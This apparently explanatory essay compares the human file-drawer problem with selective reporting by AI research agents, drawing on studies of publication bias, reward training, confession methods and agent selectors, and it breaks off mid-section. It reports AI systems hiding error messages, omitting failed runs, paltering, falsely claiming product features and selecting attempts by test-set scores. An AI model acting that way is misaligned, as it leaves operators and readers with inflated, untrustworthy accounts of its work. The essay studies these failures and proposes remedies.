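# How selective reporting by AI research agents differs from the file-drawer problem in human science

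## The file-drawer problem in human science and what the comparison with AI assumes

The file-drawer problem is the distortion of the published record that arises when scientists leave null results unpublished. A null result does not support the effect or improvement being tested, as when a drug does no better than a placebo. Scientists often file such results away and publish the others, so anyone who reads only the journals gets too favourable a picture of what works. Researchers in medicine, psychology and the social sciences have documented this habit for decades and have developed remedies, such as public registries of planned studies and journals that accept articles before the results exist.

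AI research agents raise a related problem. These agents are language models that use tools to plan experiments, run them and write up the findings with little human help. Like a scientist, an agent can run many experiments and describe only a few. Reporting some results and omitting others because of how they came out is called selective reporting. But agents work under different conditions than scientists, and remedies designed for people may depend on conditions that don't hold for agents.

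### Rosenthal's drawer

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the problem in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (1979), which notes that nobody can tell how many studies researchers have conducted but never reported. Behavioural scientists usually call a result statistically significant if data at least that striking would turn up less than 5% of the time when no effect exists. About one in twenty studies of a non-existent effect will therefore pass the test by luck, which statisticians call a Type I error. In the worst case Rosenthal described, journals publish that 5% and the other 95% stay in file drawers. He also showed how to calculate the number of filed null results that a published finding could survive, now known as the fail-safe N.

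Selective publication also misleads readers when an effect is real, though the damage is milder. Suppose 100 teams each test a memory exercise, with 50 people who do it and 50 who do not. The exercise raises scores slightly, by 0.2 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread). With groups this small, a team's estimate has to reach about 0.4 to count as significant. About 17 of the 100 teams will get there, and their estimates will average about 0.5. If only those teams publish, a reader finds 17 studies, all in favour of the exercise, with an average benefit two and a half times the true one. Nobody has lied, and each paper may describe its own experiment accurately, but the average is too high because the other 83 results are missing.

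In a 2016 post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn distinguishes the file drawer from p-hacking. Researchers file-drawer when they leave whole studies unpublished because the results failed to reach significance, and p-hack when they publish a study but leave out the analyses that failed. This distinction is clear enough for a psychologist with one experiment and one dataset, but it is harder to draw for an agent that runs dozens of experiments for a single paper.

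### Counting what went into the drawer

Measuring the file drawer requires knowing how many studies researchers conducted, published or not. Comparing journal articles with dissertations or conference papers gives a rough idea, but it doesn't rule out that the unpublished studies were of lower quality.

In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) used the archive of Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), which lists every experiment the programme has run, published or not. The US National Science Foundation funds TESS, which runs survey experiments for researchers on representative samples of American adults. Applicants compete for places, reviewers vet every design, and TESS requires samples large enough to give each experiment a reasonable chance of detecting an effect.

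Franco and colleagues searched for papers reporting the experiments from 2002 to 2012 and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they found none. They could determine both the result and the publication status of 221 studies. They classed a result as strong if the data supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses and null if the data supported few or none, relying on the researchers' own reading of their results.

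| What became of the study | Null (48 studies) | Mixed (82 studies) | Strong (91 studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never written up | 31 (65%) | 10 (12%) | 4 (4%) |
| Written up, not published | 7 (15%) | 32 (39%) | 31 (34%) |
| Published | 10 (21%) | 40 (49%) | 56 (62%) |

Strong results were about 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and about 60 points more likely to be written up. Most of the loss therefore happened before any editor saw a manuscript. Once a study was written up, its chance of publication hardly depended on the result. Journals or books published 10 of the 17 written-up null studies and 56 of the 87 strong ones. These figures don't rule out bias by journals, because 17 is a small number and the researchers who wrote up null results were presumably those with the best hopes of publishing them.

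Expected rejection was the most common reason researchers gave for not writing up a null result. Of 26 who explained their decision in detail, 15 believed the result had no publication potential, even when they found it interesting. Nine had turned to other projects. Two later published papers that supported their original hypothesis with data from smaller convenience samples, made up of participants who were easy to recruit. This is worse than publishing nothing, because the better test failed and only the weaker one was published.

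The habit seems to have weakened since, though it is hard to say by how much. Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, surveyed researchers who had applied to TESS between late 2012 and early 2018. Among the 107 funded projects, authors had left 28% of the non-significant results unwritten and published 46%. In the earlier data, they had left 65% of the null results unwritten and published 21%. The journal version, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025), also reports that the problem persists but is substantially smaller. Some of the drop may come from a change in the question. Moniz and colleagues asked only whether the result for the main hypothesis was significant and offered no category for mixed results. By that measure, 43% of the funded projects had non-significant results, about twice the 22% that Franco and colleagues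 had classed as null. The later non-significant group therefore probably includes studies that the earlier team would have called mixed, and authors seldom left mixed results unwritten even in the first decade.

### How far the problem reaches

Grant-funded survey experiments are a small and rather privileged part of social science. The evidence for a whole discipline is broader but less direct. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used a language model to extract the findings of about 100,000 articles published in 156 political science journals from 2010 to 2024. Among the nearly 40,000 articles that used statistics, 94% reported a significant finding in the abstract. Fewer than 2% reported only null results there, compared with 6.3% of preregistered studies.

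No archive lists all the studies that political scientists have conducted, so Briggs and colleagues had to estimate how many null results to expect. They assumed that three quarters of tested hypotheses are true, that a test detects a true effect 25% of the time (an average from earlier work on the discipline), and that a test of a false hypothesis produces a significant result 5% of the time. The chance of a significant result is then 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.20, so four in five tests would be null. The chance that a study with five independent tests has no significant results is 0.8⁵, or about a third.

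Only a severe filter could reconcile that third with the under 2% in the journals. On these numbers, a study in which every test came out null has about a 4% chance of being published with any null result in its abstract. Across a range of assumptions, significant results are an estimated ten to a hundred times more likely than null ones to enter the record. This estimate is only as reliable as the guesses behind it, and the method cannot separate authors' choices from editors'. Looking only at abstracts can also make the filter seem stronger than it is, because an author may report a null result in a table but leave it out of the abstract. Still, Briggs and colleagues found no reasonable combination of assumptions under which the filter became weak.

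In economics, however, *Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that null results were missing more often than others. It followed 5,057 hypotheses that researchers had registered in advance in 317 studies between 2015 and 2017. Eight to nine years later, only 42% of the hypotheses had publicly available results, but 64% of those results were null.

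The two findings are compatible because the teams counted different things. The economics studies had about sixteen hypotheses each, and a null result on one of them can appear in a public table while the abstract leads with something else. The economics result also shows that a lot of work can go unreported without biasing the record. Work dropped for reasons unrelated to its outcome, such as money running out or a co-author leaving, is only wasted effort. Bias arises only when the outcome affects what goes unreported, and a count of unreported experiments cannot show that, for people or for agents.

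### From prompt to paper

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that form an idea, write code, run experiments, analyse the results and draft the manuscript in one loop. Some systems handle only one of these stages. The survey defines a system as an agent if it, rather than a human, chooses the next action within a stage.

For example, a laboratory might have a program that correctly names the species of bird in 80% of photographs. The laboratory prompts an AI agent to find a change in the program's training that raises accuracy, and to write a paper about it. Here the laboratory is the operator, meaning the person, laboratory or company that runs an agent and decides what to publish.

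The language model at the centre of the agent only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, runs its code and stores its outputs. The model reads some earlier papers and proposes twenty changes, such as adding blurred photographs to the training data or training for longer. It writes code for each change, and the harness executes the code and returns an accuracy figure. Each such execution is called a run. The harness can also keep a run log, which records the agent's commands, code, outputs and messages.

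After twenty runs the agent has twenty accuracy figures, most of them close to 80%. A component called the selector then decides which candidate experiment the agent pursues or reports. The selector may be a line of code that sorts the runs by accuracy, or the language model itself, instructed to choose the most promising result. Here it picks the run with blurred photographs, and the model writes a paper reporting that blurring raises accuracy from 80% to 82%.

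How far a reader can trust the 82% depends on whether the selector used the test set, the data that the operator held back from development to measure final performance, to choose the winning run. Suppose the test set is 1,000 photographs. If the selector ranks the runs on other photographs and the agent scores only the winner on the test set, the figure is fair. If the selector ranks the runs by their test-set scores, it chooses partly for luck on those photographs, and the 82% is probably too high. Ding and colleagues list picking a result afterwards from many attempts as one way a machine-written paper can mislead.

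A properly guarded test set does not solve the other half of the problem, which is that the paper may mention none of the nineteen changes that did not win. Another laboratory that wants to know whether longer training helps will then find nothing, and may spend its own money to learn what the first agent already found. These nineteen runs are the agent's file drawer. Each was a separate experiment with a newly trained program, so they are closer to Rosenthal's unpublished studies than to repeated analyses of one dataset. In TESS, however, a null result usually meant that no paper appeared, whereas here the paper appears without the null results.

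### Four assumptions behind the human account

Explanations of the file-drawer problem usually leave out some of their assumptions about human science because those assumptions nearly always hold.

One assumption is that whoever reports the results has a career. The researchers who wrote to Franco and colleagues were making sensible decisions about their time in a profession that rewards publications. *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective* (2013) likewise connects selective reporting with pressure for productivity and novelty, and with low acceptance rates at journals. The bird agent is not competing for a post or a grant. It may still favour positive results, because its developers trained it by rewarding some outputs over others and because it learned from a literature with few null results, but offering prestige would not change either of these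 causes.

The file-drawer problem in human science also depends on unreported work leaving little trace. Rosenthal's difficulty was that outsiders could not see unreported studies, and even with the TESS archive, Franco and colleagues had to write to authors one by one. An AI agent's work passes through a harness that can record all of it, but outsiders may not see the record. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues classified, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the execution traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) that a reader would need to reproduce a run. A few of the 24 are older or laboratory-based systems included for contrast, but the pattern held without those that predate language models.

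The third assumption concerns the time and money an experiment takes. Experiments on people take months and are expensive, so a researcher runs few of them and has some reason to salvage each one. The TESS surveys offer only a hint that results from cheaper experiments are more likely to go unwritten. Moniz and colleagues also questioned applicants who ran their studies after TESS turned them down, mostly with inexpensive online samples. These researchers left 41% of their non-significant results unwritten, compared with 28% for the funded projects. The difference was not statistically significant, and the rejected designs may have been weaker. The bird agent's twenty runs might take an afternoon, so no single run is worth salvaging.

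*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) describes the file drawer as reasonable triage when it took readers more effort to find someone else's failed experiment than to repeat it. The essay reports no experiments, but it explains why honest scientists might have tolerated the file drawer for so long.

Finally, the human account assumes that other scientists can repeat the work. A false finding may enter the literature because the null results went unpublished, but it should not last if enough people try to build on it and fail. Re-execution means running the original code on the original data again, which catches errors and invented numbers. Replication means trying to obtain the same finding with a new implementation or new data, which can also expose a lucky result. Both require someone outside the original team with the means to do them. A psychologist can usually recruit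 another hundred participants, but an outsider repeating an agent's experiments may need the same model, the same harness and a lot of computing power.

### What each remedy relies on

Most of the human remedies depend on more than one of these assumptions. For each remedy, the table lists the assumption whose failure would weaken it most.

| Remedy | How it works | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
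| Preregistration | Researchers record the hypothesis and analysis plan before they know the results | Experiments are costly and few, so hardly anyone can run twenty and then register the winner |
| Public registries | A public list of studies lets outsiders notice which ones never reported | Unreported work otherwise leaves little trace |
| Registered Reports | A journal accepts an article on its plan, before the results exist | The reporter has a career that a guaranteed publication helps |
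| Journals for null results | Authors earn credit for findings that other journals might refuse | The reporter has a career |
| Funders' penalties | Funders impose costs on grant holders who do not write up their results | The reporter has a career and will want another grant |
| Fail-safe N | Analysts calculate how many hidden null results would overturn a finding | Experiments are costly and few, so a very large hidden number is implausible |
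| Shared code and data | Other scientists re-execute the analysis | Others can repeat the work |
| Replication | Other scientists test the finding afresh | Others can repeat the work |

Franco and colleagues proposed several of these measures, but did not expect registries, analysis plans or early review to be enough by themselves. Early evidence from psychology, cited by Briggs and colleagues, suggests that Registered Reports bring many more null results into print, but scientists have to choose to submit a Registered Report. Because so few null results ever reached a reviewer, Franco and colleagues wanted the other reforms to come with incentives for authors to write them up. They thought that designing such incentives would require a better understanding of why researchers drop a project after seeing the results.

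## Why results go unreported: careers in humans, trained rewards in agents

Many TESS researchers left null results unwritten because they expected rejection, which reflects how science rewards researchers. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, describe science as an implicit economy in which researchers compete for funding, laboratory access and talent, and invest effort in exchange for priority and reputation. Researchers gain little priority or reputation from a null result.

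Careless research methods can spread through science even if no scientist decides to cheat. In 2016 Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath published a model of how this happens, in which laboratories compete and some are more careful than others. The careless ones produce more false positives, but they also finish more studies, and positive results are easier to publish. New laboratories copy the methods of those that publish most, so careless methods take over after many generations.

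AI agents acquire some of their habits through a similar kind of selection. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more outputs like those that scored well. This process can favour reports that omit results even if the model has no ambition. An agent may also omit results because it learned to write from a literature that lacks them, or because it was asked to produce a success.

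### Learning from a literature with few null results

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, which includes scientific papers. If those papers seldom mention failed experiments, the model may learn to leave them out of the papers it writes.

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to measure how badly the literature misleads a system that learns from it. The measure, called the null result gap, is a difference between two probabilities, both for hypotheses that have reached the published literature:

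Δ = Pr(the literature presents the hypothesis as successful) − Pr(the hypothesis is true or replicates)

For psychology, Chauhan takes the second probability from a large project in which about 36% of 100 studies replicated. Chauhan supposes that the first probability is 92%, which would make the gap 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The formula also captures more than missing null results, because a field that published every study could still have a large gap if p-hacking made false hypotheses look successful.

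Chauhan then argues that AI systems widen the gap in three stages, each with its own multiplier: search tools find mostly positive papers (1.4), language models summarise them too confidently (1.3), and automated reviewers prefer confident claims (1.2). Chauhan chose these values as cautious estimates based on findings from neighbouring fields and acknowledges that none was measured on a working AI scientist. The search figure draws partly on the publication gap in the TESS data, which concerns authors, not search tools. Because every multiplier is defined to be at least 1, the model cannot show a system reducing the bias.

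Chauhan defines the resulting "amplification index" in two inconsistent ways, first as the product of the multipliers, 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 2.18, and then, using the same symbol, as that product times the gap, 0.56 × 2.18 = 1.22. With Chauhan's more conservative multipliers, the first definition gives 1.52 and the second gives 0.85, so a reader who took any value above 1 as a sign of amplification would get opposite answers. Biases that point the same way may well compound, as Chauhan argues, but these numbers are not evidence that they do.

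In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured hypotheses rather than reports. They took 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences, extracted each paper's research question and background, and removed anything that gave away the authors' hypotheses. They then asked each of 26 language models to propose as many hypotheses as the authors had, and counted how often a hypothesis predicted that an effect would be absent.

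Human authors predicted no effect in only 0.8% of papers. Every model made that prediction far less often, including a research agent that could search the web. For 90.6% of the papers whose authors had predicted no effect, none of the models did.

Bao and colleagues suggest that the models inherited their tendency to propose few null hypotheses from a literature shaped by the file drawer. A rival explanation is that later training on human preferences makes models too agreeable. But models without that training did not consistently propose more null hypotheses, which gives the first explanation some support. The comparison with humans is also not quite fair, because the human researchers had laboratory experience and preliminary results that no prompt could supply.

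An agent that never predicts a null result will still obtain plenty of them, so the finding doesn't show whether it would report them. In one relevant test, Bao and colleagues asked a language model to polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019 without changing the content, and the share of null statements stayed the same. Imitation therefore doesn't seem to make a model delete null results from a text it was told to preserve. Imitation may have more influence on which experiments an agent tries and on what it includes when it writes a paper from scratch.

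### A grader who sees only the report

Suppose a developer trains the bird agent on many similar tasks, and a grader scores each finished paper from 0 to 10. The grader doesn't see the run log, so it can't know about an agent's other experiments unless the paper mentions them. One paper leaves them out and presents only the blurred photographs and the rise from 80% to 82%. Another presents the same result and adds that nineteen other changes made no difference. If the grader finds the first paper more impressive and gives it an 8 and the second a 6, training will make papers like the first more common.

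Developers already train agents on rewards for written answers. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes training an agent to write long answers to research questions, with a rubric supplying the main reward. The developers also tried switching off a separate reward for citations midway through training. The average benchmark score was slightly higher without it (61.2 against 60.6), so a developer who watched only that score would have little reason to keep the citation reward. This agent does not run experiments, but developers of agents that do could drop a reward for complete reporting for the same reason.

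*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare outputs and an algorithm infers a reward from their choices. In the paper's model, a person sees only part of what the agent did, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer the attempt that looks better given that belief. Training then favours the behaviour that looks best to this person, which may not be the best behaviour.

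Lang and colleagues proved that when the agent that looks best to the person judging it is not the one that performs best, the trained agent must show at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, in which the person overestimates the agent's work more than they would a truly optimal agent's. The other is overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices real performance to keep the person from underestimating its work. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the person.

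In one of their examples, an agent has to install two pieces of software and can discard the error messages from the second. If the log contains no message about the second installation, the agent may have skipped it, or it may have tried it, failed and hidden the error. When the person reading the log thinks hiding is unlikely, training teaches the agent to hide errors. In simulations, the agent stopped hiding them at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted. In another example, too much suspicion leads the agent to produce long logs that the person does not want, much as a research agent might pad a paper with every failed run.

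These are tiny examples with simulated people. Lang and colleagues also leave out the case in which the agent itself describes the outcome to the person. A research agent does this, so its grader depends even more on what the agent includes.

### How large a penalty would have to be

One remedy is to check some reports against the logs and penalise omissions. Whether this works depends on five quantities. An agent gains reward g by omitting a bad result (2 points in the bird example). An auditor checks each report with probability q. When checking, the auditor detects an omission with probability d and wrongly flags a complete report with probability f. An agent that the auditor finds guilty receives a penalty P.

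On average, an omission then gains g and costs q × d × P, while a complete report costs q × f × P because of false alarms. Honesty pays only if the extra cost of omission exceeds the gain:

q(d − f)P > g

The table shows how large the penalty must be for a gain of 2 points.

| Share of reports audited (q) | Omissions detected (d) | False alarms (f) | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 2.5 points |
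| 10% | 90% | 10% | 25 points |
| 10% | 60% | 10% | 40 points |
| 10% | 30% | 20% | 200 points |

Penalties must be large to deter selective reporting when audits are rare, and much larger when audits are inaccurate. If the auditor accuses honest and selective agents equally often (d = f), no penalty is large enough. Large penalties also hurt honest agents. In the last row, an agent that reports everything loses an average of 4 points to false accusations, while a perfect paper earns 10.

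The same inequality applies to a scientist weighing the risk of an inspection, but a scientist may respond to the threat of a penalty alone. Reinforcement learning responds to the scores that agents actually receive, so the developer has to audit agents during training. Penalties can also teach an agent to conceal its omissions better, which lowers d. A complete run log should make omissions easier to detect, though how much easier depends on how well auditors can read it.

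### What a reader can infer from silence

Auditing would matter less if readers treated every omission as bad news. In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom analysed sellers who can prove the quality of their products but are free to stay silent. Buyers who know that a seller has this evidence will take silence as a sign of poor quality. The best of the silent sellers can then do better by showing their evidence, which makes the remaining silent sellers look worse. The next best therefore show theirs too, and so on until only the sellers with the worst products have nothing to gain by disclosing.

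This argument fails if buyers cannot be sure the evidence exists. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that people with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for people with no news.

In a simple case, a result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a reader who knew that no experiment had taken place would assume 0.5. The sender has a result with probability p and hides it if it is worse than what the reader will assume from silence. If the reader allows for this, the sender hides every result below (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p. This cut-off is 0.41 when p is 0.5, 0.24 when p is 0.9 and 0.09 when p is 0.99.

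Someone who reads the bird agent's paper knows that the agent ran at least one experiment, but not how many. The reader therefore can't distinguish the nineteen unreported null results from experiments that were never run. If the harness published only the number of runs, the reader would know that nineteen results were missing and could interpret the paper accordingly.

In *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, Henry (2009) studied a biased sender who decides how much research to do and what to disclose. When the reader cannot observe the amount of research, the sender does more than if the reader could, and discloses everything. The sender is worse off, but society may benefit from the extra research, so a rule that forces disclosure can do harm. This result holds in equilibrium, where the reader correctly anticipates how much research the sender will do. Few readers could anticipate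 this for an agent whose experiments cost almost nothing and whose budget they don't know.

All these models also assume a reader who asks why something is missing. A grader used to train an agent may score only the text it receives. Bao and colleagues found that language models acting as judges gave nearly every hypothesis an upper-middling score, while experts marked weak ones harshly. The study tested judgements of ideas, not finished papers, but it gives little reason to expect an automated grader to treat missing results as a bad sign by default.

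### Instructions that ask for a success

The laboratory in the bird example asked for a change that raises accuracy and a paper about it, but did not ask for a list of the changes that failed. An agent that followed this request closely could leave out the nineteen null results even if its training had no flaws.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found that instructions alone can make a model more misleading. When they asked AI assistants to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with commercial interests, the assistants produced more of all four kinds of misleading language the team measured than they did with ordinary prompts. One kind was paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression, such as mentioning a fund's strong past returns but omitting its high risks. An agent that describes only its best run may also be paltering.

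Agents can also be told to report failures. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents take illegitimate shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, instructs agents to log each experiment when it is done and gives them a template for the final summary that includes a place for informative discarded experiments. A lack of instructions therefore can't explain why failures go unreported, although the agent still decides which discarded experiments count as informative.

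Some agents report negative results even when a more attractive story is available. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents began with marketable claims and gave them up in favour of negative results. The reviewers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more compelling, although 7 of 11 people had expected the agent to p-hack or cherry-pick. Subagents did invent or misrepresent results in five instances, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft.

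Two case studies cannot show how often agents behave this well. Some collaborators also objected that settling on a negative result too early was a bit like gaming the reward. A null result may be the easiest result to report if the grader accepts it without checking how hard the agent tried. An agent's bias therefore need not favour positive results. If the reward for null results were too high, the record would fill with failures from experiments that agents had made little effort to get working.

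### Experiments that change the reward

Liang and colleagues compared small language models before and after training them to please users. The models acted as shopping assistants with information about each product, while the shopper could see only the price. When the information showed that a product lacked a feature the shopper wanted, one model claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before the training and 67.9% afterwards. When the information was missing, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

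The model's statements became less dependent on the facts, although separate questions about what it took to be true suggested that it had not become much more confused about them. Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, increased more than the other kinds of misleading language, and the harm it did to shoppers' decisions nearly doubled. This fits the account of a grader who sees only part of the evidence, but the models were small and are now old, and they were selling products rather than reporting experiments.

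A reward for pleasing people gives a model some incentive to mislead them. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the reward does not depend on whether the model admits failure. The main task was an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. The model first learned from examples to admit when an attempt had failed. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it only for solutions that a program verified as correct.

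Feng and colleagues repeated this training 20 times with the same small model, changing only the random choices. The final share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49%, and the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average admission rate fell only slightly, from 68% to 63%, and the rate rose in as many runs as it fell. Restarting ten times from a single half-trained model, with different random choices from then on, produced admission rates from 11% to 88%. Even changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which should have made no mathematical difference, could change the rate substantially.

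A reward that ignores honesty therefore doesn't necessarily destroy it, but whether honesty survives is largely a matter of chance. Training also puts some indirect pressure against admissions of failure, because they appear in failed answers and the algorithm lowers the probability of everything in those answers. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding admissions from this effect raised disclosure by 19 percentage points on average. Larger follow-ups did not show that shielding made the results more consistent, so the effect cannot explain the wide spread between runs.

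Feng and colleagues also reduced that spread by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed answers. The penalty roughly halved the variation in disclosure, though the model solved somewhat fewer puzzles. With a larger model, the same penalty cut the share of failures falsely claimed as successes from 27% to 14%. The researchers note that the instability is not universal, since smaller tests with other model families did not show such a large spread.

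Rewarding honesty directly is another option. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed and assesses whether it did. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases.

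Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare the method to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for its bad behaviour. A confession cannot lower the score for the main answer, so concealment gains nothing and g in the audit inequality is zero. Honesty is then the better choice whenever d exceeds f, however small the penalty. In their example, the grader accepts a false confession half the time. An honest confession is better if the grader accepts it more often than that, which should be easy to achieve when the model can point to exactly what it did wrong.

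One experiment supports this reasoning. The OpenAI researchers used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to trick the grader in its answers, for example by writing false word counts after its sentences. Its confessions still became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept. Later training made confessions more complete on most tests, but Barak and colleagues saw an apparent decline on one that involved deliberately poor performance. They also note that a model might answer the questions it receives honestly without disclosing what nobody thought to ask about. Null results could go unreported this way. If nobody instructed the agent to report every run, leaving out nineteen of them may not count as a failure to follow instructions, and the confession could truthfully omit them too.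 The confession is also separate from the paper, so the operator may learn about the missing runs without the journal's readers finding out.

None of these experiments isolates selective reporting. Liang and colleagues measured misleading sales talk, Feng and colleagues measured whether a model reports that a single attempt failed, and OpenAI measured whether a model discloses that it broke instructions. A direct test would train copies of one research agent under rewards that differ only in whether the grader favours positive results. Each copy would then run the same experiments, and researchers would count how many of its null results it reported.

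### Remedies that act on motive

Promotions, funders' penalties and courses in research integrity don't directly affect an agent, because it has no career. They may still influence its operator, who has careers or profits to think about. For the agent itself, a course would have to be training or instructions. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should receive credit and carry verifiable reputations. That might make sanctions effective against agents, but it could also recreate the human reason for hiding null results.

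Changing motives is not a sure remedy, even among people. In *On Fraud* (2017), the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright used a model of academic publishing to examine the idea that scientists commit fraud because they care too much about credit. Making them care about truth as much as credit changed the situations in which fraud benefited them, but gave no reason to expect fewer of those situations. Similarly, an agent rewarded for convincing readers of true claims might omit a null result because it looked like a fluke.

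Developers, however, can change an agent's reward directly, which no university can do with a scientist's ambitions. They can use an outcome-blind reward, a training or selection reward that does not depend on whether the result was positive. For example, a grader could score the design of the bird experiments and how correctly the report describes them, without knowing whether accuracy rose. To check that the grader is blind to the outcome, the developer could submit the same report twice, once with the results reversed, and compare the scores.

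Rewarding an agent regardless of its results removes one reason to omit null results, but doesn't give it a reason to include them. Feng and colleagues' experiments suggest that disclosure may then vary widely from one training run to the next. The developer would also have to reward complete reporting, which requires someone to compare the report with the run log. And if a selector passes only the winning run to the model that writes the paper, the paper will omit the other runs even if the model reports everything it receives.

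A fully outcome-blind reward gives an agent no incentive to look for discoveries, because it rewards a failure as much as a discovery. The confession experiments suggest a way to keep that incentive. The harness could measure the improvement directly, on photographs that the agent never sees, and reward the agent for it. A separate grader could reward the report only for being accurate and complete, so the agent would gain nothing by hiding failed attempts.

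A change to the reward would reach every copy of the model at once, whereas reformers in human science have to persuade scientists one at a time. But a mistake in the reward would also reach every copy. Scientists differ in their habits, so a careful group may publish what a careless one leaves out, but a thousand copies of one agent may all omit the same kind of result. A developer also can't assume that a training recipe that worked once will work again. Feng and colleagues trained 20 models with a single recipe, and a developer who had tested only the most honest one would have badly misjudged the rest.

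## What current agents select, omit and invent

The selector alone can make a paper selective, even if the model that writes the paper reports the results it is given accurately. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested the selectors of Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a research project from an idea to a finished paper.

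### A selector that sees the test scores

Luo and colleagues needed a task that could not have appeared in the training data of the systems' language models, since a model that has memorized the answer can do well without doing research. They invented a puzzle in which a hidden rule accepts some strings of coloured shapes and rejects others. For example, the rule might accept only strings with exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. Each system had to develop a program that learns the rule from 20,000 labelled strings. Another 5,000 strings formed the validation set, which researchers use to compare versions of a program during development, and 10,000 formed the test set.

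Both systems carried out full research projects on the puzzle and logged every attempt. From each of 20 projects, the researchers picked five attempts that ranked in the same order, from best to worst, on the training, validation and test data. They showed these five to the system's own selector and recorded which one it chose.

Then they inverted the test scores, so that the attempt with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score and the attempt with the worst had the best. Everything else stayed the same, and the selector chose again. With ten repetitions per project, each system went through 200 trials with the original scores and 200 with the inverted ones.

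The change affected both selectors' choices. It would not affect a sound selector, which would compare the attempts on the validation data and leave the test set for a single final measurement.

| Attempt's rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores inverted | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores inverted |
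|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8% | 20.5% | 8% | 1% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3% | 15% | 2.5% | 15% |
| 5 (worst) | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

Agent Laboratory chose the worst attempt 10% of the time, up from 1%, and The AI Scientist v2 chose it 49% of the time, up from 0%. Each system's 200 choices came from only 20 projects, so they are not independent observations. Still, The AI Scientist v2's 98 choices of the worst attempt must have come from at least ten projects. Agent Laboratory's 20 could have come from as few as two, though the fall in its choices of the best attempt must have involved at least seven.

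The inversion also produces combinations of scores that would rarely occur naturally. A careful researcher might well distrust an attempt that did well in development and then failed on the test set, but would also distrust one that did badly throughout development and then scored highest on it. The AI Scientist v2 chose the latter about half the time.

Selecting among attempts can inflate a paper's reported score even when the agent has no intent to mislead. In both Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, the selector had access to the test results along with the plan and the code. Agent Laboratory's selector scores each attempt between 0 and 1 and keeps the highest-scoring one, while The AI Scientist v2's selector compares all the attempts together and picks one. A psychologist who files away a null result knows about it, but these systems choose an attempt before the writing starts,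 and the paper can describe that attempt accurately and still give an inflated score. Developers could fix the inflation by withholding the test scores until the selector has chosen, although the losing attempts would still be missing from the paper.

The models in this experiment are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. Luo and colleagues ran The AI Scientist v2 with OpenAI's o3-mini as its coding model because Anthropic had marked the default, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for later withdrawal in August 2025. The design fault could easily persist with newer models, since a better model that receives test scores can still base its choices on them.

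Some of the systems' other choices were arbitrary and did not favour good results. In one test, the researchers offered two equally valid measures of accuracy and corrupted the test data so that one came out lower. When the instructions listed a particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower one. When it had to pick four datasets out of 20, it usually took the first four on the list.

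The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets when it could see the best previous score on each one. It made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it could not see the scores. Unlike choosing by position on a list, which is careless but doesn't make the record more favourable, choosing datasets on which high scores are easy to get does bias the record.

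### Switching the data without saying so

Luo and colleagues also checked whether the systems cheated by training on the test set. They mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test strings at random, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly could score only about 80% or 70%. A system that reported a much higher score must have done something improper.

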